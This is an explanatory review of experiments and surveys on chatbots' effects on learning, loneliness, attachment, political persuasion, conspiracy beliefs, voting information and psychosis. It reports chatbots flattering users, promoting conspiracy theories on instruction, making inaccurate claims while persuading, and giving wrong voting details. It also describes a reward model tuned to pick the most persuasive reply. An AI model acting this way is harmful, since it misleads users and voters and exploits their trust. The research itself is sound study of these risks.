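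*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested something much closer to that. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes at a Turkish high school, nearly a thousand pupils in all, to practise mathematics in one of three ways. One group had only their books and notes. A second could also use a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ChatGPT, and a third had a version that used teachers' notes to give hints and avoid revealing the answers. Everyone then took an exam without AI.

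| Help during practice | Practice score compared with books and notes alone | Exam score compared with books and notes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often just asked it for the answer. They did better while they had it and worse after it was taken away, but they didn't think they had learned less. Pupils can easily mistake the chatbot's performance for their own, and a teacher who sees only the homework may also mistake it for the pupil's.

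The hints prevented most of the harm, but pupils who received them scored no higher on the exam than pupils who had no chatbot, so this trial found no lasting benefit from tutoring. The two experiments' results may differ partly because Kestin's tutor taught new material in a planned sequence, while the Turkish pupils used the chatbot only to practise after a lesson from their teacher. In both experiments, the result depended heavily on whether the chatbot made students do the thinking.

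The Turkish experiment is good evidence that relying on a chatbot can stop people from acquiring a skill. Whether it also erodes existing skills is a separate question, since an accountant who has done a task by hand for 20 years may forget it slowly or relearn it quickly. To find out, researchers would have to give experienced workers a chatbot for months, withhold it from a similar group, then test both groups without it.

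## Experiments on loneliness and attachment

Attachment to a chatbot takes longer to form than an opinion about a quarrel, so researchers who study it have to have participants talk with chatbots for weeks. Their trials also address whether chatbots make people lonely or people turn to them because they are already lonely, a question that Gallup's survey of young people left open.

### A month with ChatGPT

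The Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran one of the largest of these trials. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes of conversation with three kinds of subject. People either typed, spoke with a neutral, professional voice or spoke with a more expressive and emotionally engaging one. Some could discuss anything, some got a personal prompt each day, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, and others got an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

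Questionnaires covered loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence (feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it), and problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life).

| Outcome | Voice compared with text | Personal topics compared with free choice | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Socialising | No significant difference reported | No significant difference reported | Lower |
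| Emotional dependence | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| Problematic use | Lower | Lower | Higher |

On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the month, but they also socialised slightly less. Neither change is evidence about ChatGPT's effect, because the study had no control group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a student well-being app called Flourish, did include a control group without the app. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, probably because students make friends during term, so only the extra fall among students with the app is evidence that it helped.

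The last column of the table needs a different caution because participants chose how long to talk, although the researchers assigned how they talked and about what. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, but not for later events, such as a breakup that left someone lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Even the heavy users in this trial didn't talk to it for very long. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the highest was 28.

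The differences in the first two columns do come from random assignment, but they were about a tenth of a point or less, on scales that mostly ran from 1 to 4 or 1 to 5. The advantage of voice is also less certain than it looks, because Fang and colleagues compared people who spent equal time with ChatGPT, and the voices themselves led people to talk longer. People averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. A comparison at six minutes therefore matches unusually keen typists with typical speakers, who may have differed in ways that had nothing to do with the voice.

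In chat records, Phang and colleagues found more emotion in voice conversations than in typed ones. Fang and colleagues found the opposite when they randomly assigned people to voice or text and applied the same classifiers to their conversations. A likely explanation is that people who want to talk about their feelings choose voice, and that voice itself does not make them more emotional.

### Trials with a group that had no chatbot

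In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University randomly assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (which covers belonging and satisfaction with one's social life) or in how much they said the activity had affected their relationships.

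Only 155 people finished the trial, fewer than 80 in each group. A trial of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread), so this one could easily have missed a smaller effect.

The groups did differ in their desire to connect. On days 7 and 14, the Replika group scored about 1.95 on a five-point scale and the word-game group just under 1.5, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. The questions asked whether people wanted company, support or someone to talk to "right now", but didn't specify human company. A higher score could mean that Replika had encouraged people to seek company or had left them wanting more.

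Guingrich and Graziano think anthropomorphism explains which people a companion chatbot affects. Participants who most wanted company at the start saw Replika as more human-like. Those who saw it as more human-like said it had a larger effect, usually a good one, on their interactions with family and friends. Initial loneliness did not predict how human-like Replika seemed. This counts against one part of Epley's theory, that lonely people see machines as more human-like.

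Nobody randomised how human-like Replika seemed, however, so the links in this chain are correlations, even though the trial itself was randomised. People who enjoy Replika may simply describe both the chatbot and its effects generously. Participants who saw Replika as more human-like believed it had improved their relationships, but they scored no differently from the others on the separate scale of social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) also reports that Replika was not especially hard to give up, and that four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming.

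UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial in which 296 first-term university students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive chatbot called Sam or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, by around 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to it.

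Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to return empathy when it came from a person. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it. That is plausible, but a fellow student is also someone they might meet in person, and the trial can't separate the two explanations.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported a more favourable result in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), finding that an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as contact with another person. Their work was short-term, however, and a chatbot can improve someone's mood for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Sam's effect on mood is consistent with such a short-term benefit.

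### How warm the chatbot is

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how far a chatbot behaved like someone seeking a relationship. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, found a pattern in the internal numbers of Meta's Llama 3.1 that corresponds to relationship-seeking, and added or subtracted it while the model wrote. This method can adjust the behaviour by degrees and is harder for users to override than a written instruction. The warmest of the five versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and acted invested in the user. The coldest was formal and distant.

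Each of 2,028 UK adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. The table compares the two warm versions with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Effect of warmth | Change over the month |
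|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | 11 points higher in the first session | The lead shrank to 4 points |
| Feeling understood by it | 10 points higher on average | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6 points higher on average | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher at the end | Measured only before and after |

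People came to enjoy the warm versions less but grew sadder about parting from them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people keep wanting something after they stop liking it. Most of the increase in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may have been an ordinary reaction to saying goodbye. At the end, 44% chose to spend extra time on their goodbyes.

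The effect of warmth on attachment generally peaked at the second-warmest version, and people found the warmest one less appealing. The researchers also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that models had become warmer over that period. The typical 2025 model fell between the unaltered Llama and the version that produced the most attachment.

Over the month, about 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern was only about four percentage points more common among people who had a warm version than among those who had a cold one, so most of the people who showed it would probably have done so with a cold chatbot too. The pattern comes from trends in questionnaire answers and is not a diagnosis of addiction.

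Warmth had no measurable effect on emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. To see whether the personal conversations had caused harm, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people from another study who had had a single conversation a month earlier. Talking about politics seemed to have helped slightly, while talking about personal matters seemed to have had no effect. This evidence is tentative because the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

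A month of talking to a warm version also raised participants' belief that AI really is conscious by about five points out of 100, though most still thought it wasn't. A single conversation did not raise it. National surveys have found little change in such beliefs, but most respondents had not spent a month talking to a chatbot designed to seem warm.

### Chatbots and the people around the user

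Flattery from a chatbot can change how users feel about other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most discussed personal dilemmas 12 times with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest had no chatbot. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one, but spent no less time with other people. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people they knew, with a gap of 0.13 points instead of 0.56.

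The researchers chose dilemmas in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so flattery may have less effect in everyday conversations. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it had understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

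Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Tailored to you*, tested whether people feel closer to a chatbot that knows about them. They had 992 people ask a chatbot for advice about relationships on five consecutive days. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, whether it remembered earlier conversations, had a summary of their answers to a questionnaire or knew nothing about them. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory made little difference to attachment. Repeated contact may be enough to make people feel closer to a chatbot, at least at first. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, gave 110 people who already had AI companions an unfamiliar, generic chatbot. By the third week, their view of it had become much more like their view of their own companions.

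By the end of Akbulut and colleagues' trial, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen in two of the three groups. But everyone in the trial used AI, so some of these changes could have come from answering the same questions twice.

Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away, randomly assigning 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, enough to move a person in the middle of 100 people ranked by loneliness about four places toward the least lonely end. The two-week group also saw more people in person, and some described asking relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from ChatGPT. People in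 this group were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, though their mood and general well-being had not improved.

About 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, but the result was similar after the researchers adjusted for this. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those facing two weeks without AI may have made a special effort to see people. Anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week could not take part, which probably excluded the people most attached to it.

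### Following users for a year

Most of these trials lasted a month or less. A panel study, which surveys the same people more than once, can cover a longer period and follow people who chose AI companions for themselves. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later.

Two surveys, unlike one, let researchers compare people who started with similar well-being. Among such people, those who a year later were using the chatbots more intensively, more often for company, or for more personal disclosures tended to have lower well-being. They also spent less time with others in person. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the lack of human contact mainly explains the lower well-being.

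Zhang and colleagues measured in-person contact only in the second survey, along with current chatbot use and well-being, so the panel data leave other explanations possible. Someone who lost a job halfway through the year might have withdrawn from friends, become unhappy and turned to Character.AI, in any order. Chatbot use in the first survey is better evidence about timing, and it did not directly predict later well-being once the researchers accounted for later use.

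Reduced human contact also explains less of the link between intensity of use and well-being than the conclusion suggests. Users one standard deviation above average in intensity had 0.17 standard deviations less in-person contact, and each standard deviation of contact was associated with about 0.14 standard deviations more well-being. Multiplying these gives a loss of about 0.02 through reduced contact. The remaining link between intensity and well-being was 0.06, more than twice as large. It was not statistically significant, but that does not mean it was zero.

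Almost two-thirds of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the website that recruited them. Those who returned had started with lower well-being and used chatbots less intensively. Zhang and colleagues corrected for such differences, but they could do so only for those the first survey recorded.

A larger study with more surveys got different results depending on how it measured loneliness. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries four times over a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, more social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness later. When they used a broader and more stable measure, feeling disconnected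 predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. The study is therefore better evidence that lonely people turn to chatbots than that chatbots make them lonelier, and Folk and Dunn urge caution because the analysis was exploratory.

### Average users and heavy users

The trials suggest that talking to a general chatbot or companion for a few minutes a day has, on average, little or no effect on loneliness over several weeks, though they don't rule out a small benefit or harm. Flourish shows that an app designed for well-being can do better. These trials recruited mainly students and people who take surveys online. Dunn told UBC that companions might be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, whom the students in her trial did not represent.

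None of these trials assigned people to spend hours a day with an AI companion, so the evidence about heavy users comes mostly from correlations, which generally point toward worse outcomes. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes lower well-being among people with few social contacts who sought emotional support from companions. The participants who talked longest in Fang and colleagues' study were also worse off.

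Zhao and colleagues found that the time people spent on ChatGPT each day made no difference to how much their loneliness fell when they gave it up, although people who had used it for more months or years benefited more. If long hours themselves caused loneliness, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most, so the finding weakens the case against long hours. But the participants mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and hours of companionship may have a different effect.

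Kirk and colleagues come closest to providing randomised evidence about companionship. When participants discussed personal matters with a warm chatbot, about one extra person in every 11 came to want it more while liking it less. Those participants talked to it for at most ten minutes each weekday, and a month of this did not measurably damage their social health. Heavy use of a companion is a reasonable warning sign that someone is struggling, but these studies can't show how often the chatbot is part of the cause.

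## Experiments on political persuasion, and what chatbots tell voters

Unlike in the trials of advice and companionship, researchers studying political persuasion give a chatbot a political position to argue for and measure how far people move towards it.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Participants first rate how strongly they agree with a policy statement, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. They then discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. A randomly chosen control group chats about a neutral topic or has no conversation, and the researchers compare the groups' final ratings. If people with the same starting views average 60 after a persuasive conversation and 50 after a neutral one, the effect is 10 points. That average could come from everyone moving 10 points, or from a fifth of people moving 50 points and the rest not at all, so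 it doesn't mean that one person in ten changed sides.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three such experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it had written. The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions.

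| Change | Average gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 points |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, similar in size but with different later training | 3.5 points |
| Software that chose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies (freely available models) | 2.3 points |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 points |
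| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

The software that chose between replies was a reward model, like the ones companies use to train chatbots, except that it predicted how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. It raised the effect of a small version of Llama from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as that of a much larger commercial model. A group with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any provider's permission.

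Tailoring arguments to each person was the weakest of the five changes, though many people had feared that chatbots would persuade this way. Techniques from psychology did not do especially well either. Appealing to the listener's moral values, for instance, worked less well than just telling the model to be persuasive. The most successful instruction told the model to provide a lot of information.

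That information was often wrong. Across all the conversations, a fact-checking program rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would move people by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average one. It would also make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average chatbot made between five and six, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

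The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones.

### Contests with human experts

If volume persuades people, a chatbot should beat even very skilled humans, because nobody can type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), using 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the experiments on opinions, participants discussed a British policy question with either an AI or a human, without knowing which. A control group talked to ChatGPT about a neutral subject.

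| Human persuaders | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional fundraisers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Even so, none of the ordinary people, tournament performers or debaters reliably did better than the AI's average.

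Later, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had changed people's opinions, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness did not improve significantly, and the AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

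The AI lost its lead when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, and it then did equally well as the coached debaters. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when more claims were false. The AI's advantage in these debates therefore seems to come from how much material it can produce, and doesn't seem to require special insight into people.

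That explanation is probably right, but the experiment did not isolate it. The researchers controlled the length and speed of replies, and the number of claims fell as a result. Slower replies also gave people more time to think of objections, and people felt that the slower AI understood them less well. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) argues that in all such experiments, random assignment shows the effect of being put into a certain kind of conversation, but what comes up in it depends partly on the participant.

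The last experiment tested whether the AI could persuade people to donate money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 fundraisers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence.

The number of claims explains this result less well. The AI had instructions to describe what a donation achieves, and earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that information-heavy conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action. Participants also rated the AI above the fundraisers on every tactic the researchers asked about, but this may only mean they felt persuaded. The sums were tiny and came from money people had just been given. All of these contests were in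 writing and between strangers, so a fundraiser on the doorstep or a trusted friend might do much better.

### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Chatbots can use the same flow of facts to talk people out of false beliefs. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory to explain their reasons to a GPT-4 model, which answered with evidence against the theory. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the change lasted at least two months. The result was striking because many psychologists had thought that conspiracy believers hardly respond to evidence.

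Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, then tested whether the method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

| Chatbot | Change in belief when told to argue against | Change in belief when told to argue for |
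|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 points | +13.6 points |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | −11.0 points | +4.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 points | +23.2 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 points | +16.1 points |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 points | +20.9 points |

On average, the truth had no built-in advantage. GPT-4o promoted the theories in 97% of conversations, with or without its ordinary safeguards. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Providers can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, though most had not done so.

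Telling GPT-4o to be accurate removed much of the harm and kept most of the benefit. In about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often arguing against the theory once it began presenting accurate facts. In the rest, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. The sycophantic chatbot in Chandra and colleagues' simulation did the same when it could no longer invent evidence, so checking each claim separately won't catch every misleading argument.

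Corrections worked well. After ordinary GPT-4o had promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and gave them a second conversation that rebutted the false claims. Their belief in the theory then fell to slightly below its starting point. But the correction followed immediately and came with an admission that they had been misled, which people outside an experiment would rarely get.

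In the experiment with the newer models, participants also wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Conversations that argued against a theory reduced the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Conversations that promoted one raised it by at most 9 points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. A chatbot may therefore persuade people to believe a theory without making them spread it.

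Everyone in these experiments started out undecided, so the results don't show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic. The experiments also had no control group, because earlier ones had found almost no change in people who discussed something else.

### From experiment to election

A campaign can't assume that AI will move voters by the 13 or so points it moved people in Hackenburg and colleagues' contests. Those participants received about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. In the 2025 experiments, people could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so many must have found the conversation interesting. But they had all signed up for research. Most voters who get a text message from a campaign haven't asked for one, and many will ignore it.

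Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, and 2% of them reply and talk long enough to hear the argument. If one in 50 of those 20,000 people votes differently as a result, the campaign gains 400 voters. The numbers are invented, but they show why a campaign may gain more from reaching twice as many people than from a slightly more persuasive chatbot, though opponents can text the same voters too.

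The effects also fade. In the 2025 study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Five to ten months after the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading matters less if the conversation takes place the day before the vote, and none of these studies tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

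Opinions on a policy may also be easier to shift than the choice of a candidate, which many people settle long before election day. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which chatbots also shifted voters' preferences among candidates.

Reaching people is not difficult when voters start the conversation themselves. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked 2,140 US adults about the coming midterm elections. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, 12% to find out how to vote, and 10% to decide whom to vote for. These groups may overlap. Ten percent of American adults is more than 25 million people, though AP-NORC describes these shares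 as small. Another survey, by the National Conference on Citizenship, found that two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Its question may have covered more kinds of use, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

People who start these conversations mostly want information. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) classified 248,935 political messages from users to chatbots, and 64.7% asked for information or an explanation. The chatbot normally has no instructions to persuade these users, so the 13-point effect doesn't apply. Hackenburg and colleagues, however, cite studies in which ordinary exchanges shifted people's political views even though nobody had told the chatbot to persuade.

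A voter who asks for information may also be less on guard than one who gets a message from a campaign. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. A provider could exploit that trust by adding a few lines to the chatbot's hidden instructions, and users would have little chance of noticing. Providers are therefore potentially more powerful than any campaign that has to text strangers. Voters also depend on them to get ordinary facts right.

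### Chatbots compared with search

Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that without a chatbot, few voters would spend hours researching candidates in a county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an internet search over a chatbot a year earlier, but that AI tools were becoming more accurate.

Luettgau and colleagues, who also ran the experiment on personal advice, compared chatbots with internet search in randomised trials in the UK (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2026). People who researched political questions with a chatbot gained about as much knowledge as people who searched for themselves. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) found that users of a chatbot built to explain parties' positions felt they had learned about politics. This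 is much weaker evidence, because the study relied on users' own impressions and did not compare the chatbot with search.

In a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots failed on false propaganda stories less often than ordinary search results did. But the AI summaries at the top of search pages left false stories unchallenged more often than the results beneath them did. Many more Americans read these summaries than use chatbots for politics, so the good results for chatbots cover only part of what voters see.

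A voter who knows the arguments about immigration still needs the right registration deadline. A model can usually find rebuttals to a widely reported false story, but a county's rule about postal ballots may appear on only one official page, and last year's version may still be online.

### Wrong answers about voting

Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google search. The questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics contained a wrong or outdated fact, and that 5.9% could mislead a voter into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required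 step.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. McQue (2026) reported the companies' replies for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings. NPR also tested five chatbots, and four listed candidates to vote for when its reporters pressed them.

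Anthropic's objection also applies to an earlier test with a similar result. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) examined 2,400 answers from six models for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. The test used developer interfaces for five of the six. In English, 12% of answers to ordinary questions about voting were outdated or wrong, and another 16% were incomplete or unclear. GPT-5.5 answered accurately and completely 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

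These rates probably overstate the problem for the country as a whole, because the researchers chose ten states with changing rules or a history of disputes. They also asked each question only once, so small differences between models may be due to chance. But the models rarely endorsed false claims about topics such as voting by non-citizens. None did so more than 4% of the time, although Muse Spark and Gemini often hedged.

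Answers were worse in Spanish, with 55% accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting led to a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Spanish-speaking voters who struggle with English-language election websites may have the most to gain from a chatbot, but they are more likely to get no help from it.

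Chatbots also struggled to work out what would be on a particular ballot. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), the *Washington Post* requested guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots failed to name a congressional district in 48% of more than 3,000 guides. They named the wrong one in 22% of the rest, so about 11% of all the guides directed the voter to the wrong race. ChatGPT listed a Senate election in Missouri that wasn't taking place.

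The published error rates range widely because the tests count different things. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections. A long answer has more chances to contain a mistake than a short one, and many mistakes wouldn't affect anyone's vote. The 5.9% figure is the most useful for estimating practical harm. If 12% of adults asked how to vote and 5.9% of them received a misleading answer, that would be about seven in every 1,000 adults. The real number is probably lower, because some people only planned to ask, many check elsewhere, and ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, made fewer errors than Claude or Copilot. But a voter who misses a deadline loses that vote permanently, while most of the effect of a persuasive conversation wears off.

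Some of the errors came from other AI products. ChatGPT repeated a wrong district in Georgia that the *Post* traced to a small website that labelled much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner corrected the error after the newspaper got in touch. Campaigns could also influence chatbots through the web pages they draw on, but NOTUS, an American political news outlet, found that most campaigns had made little effort to do so. In the nonprofit's test, campaign websites made up only 4.6% of the sources that chatbots cited.

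OpenAI and Anthropic told the *Post* that they had partnered with Democracy Works, which supplies official voting information. Amazon paused voter guides on its assistant Alexa after the newspaper reported Alexa's errors. Most chatbots warned users that a guide might be wrong or directed them to official websites, but often only at the end of a long, partly incorrect answer. Jevin West of the University of Washington told the *Post* that voters should check official sources, "but that's not where consumers are going".

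## What clinical records, case reports and lawsuits show

Apart from chat records, the evidence linking chatbots to psychosis and suicide comes mainly from hospital notes, doctors' reports on individual patients, and court filings.

### Searching hospital records

The largest search of hospital records began after clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with delusions related to AI. A delusion is a false belief that someone holds firmly despite clear evidence against it. It is one of the main symptoms of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality.

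Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. The centre provided mental health care to 215,712 patients between December 2022 and April 2026, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). The researchers classed 28 of them (0.013%) as having AI-associated psychosis, meaning psychosis linked to chatbot use.

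An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains how the researchers found these patients. They searched the records for words such as "AI" and "ChatGPT", then kept only those that were about AI and had a main diagnosis that included psychosis. Three raters read the notes of the 73 patients who remained. Besides the 28 with AI-associated psychosis, 17 had used AI in ways that seemed neutral, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented use of a chatbot.

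Delusions often draw on the technology of the day. People with psychosis believed that radios and televisions were sending them messages long before chatbots existed. Someone who thinks an AI is spying on them may never have talked to one. Counting every delusion about AI, including those of the other 28 patients, would have doubled the researchers' total.

Of the patients with AI-associated psychosis, 61% were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot. That is plausible, but the difference could also reflect age and record-keeping. First episodes usually come in early adulthood, when people use chatbots most. Doctors also probably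 take a fuller history from a new patient than from one they have known for years, so some of the comparison patients may have used chatbots without anyone recording it.

In 64% of the cases, the raters judged that the chatbot had amplified symptoms the patient already had. In 21%, the chatbot was the object of the delusion, and it rarely seemed to have set off new symptoms. The raters worked from doctors' notes and used a rating system that nobody has validated clinically. A note written on admission may not show whether a patient's first strange idea came before or after their first conversation with the chatbot.

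### Timing and missed cases

Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But the number of people using ChatGPT was also growing quickly. Suppose it averaged 100 million weekly users in the 17 months of the study before the release and 500 million in the 23 months after, roughly in line with OpenAI's totals. If the risk to each user had stayed the same, about 87% of the cases, or 24 of the 28, would have come after the release.

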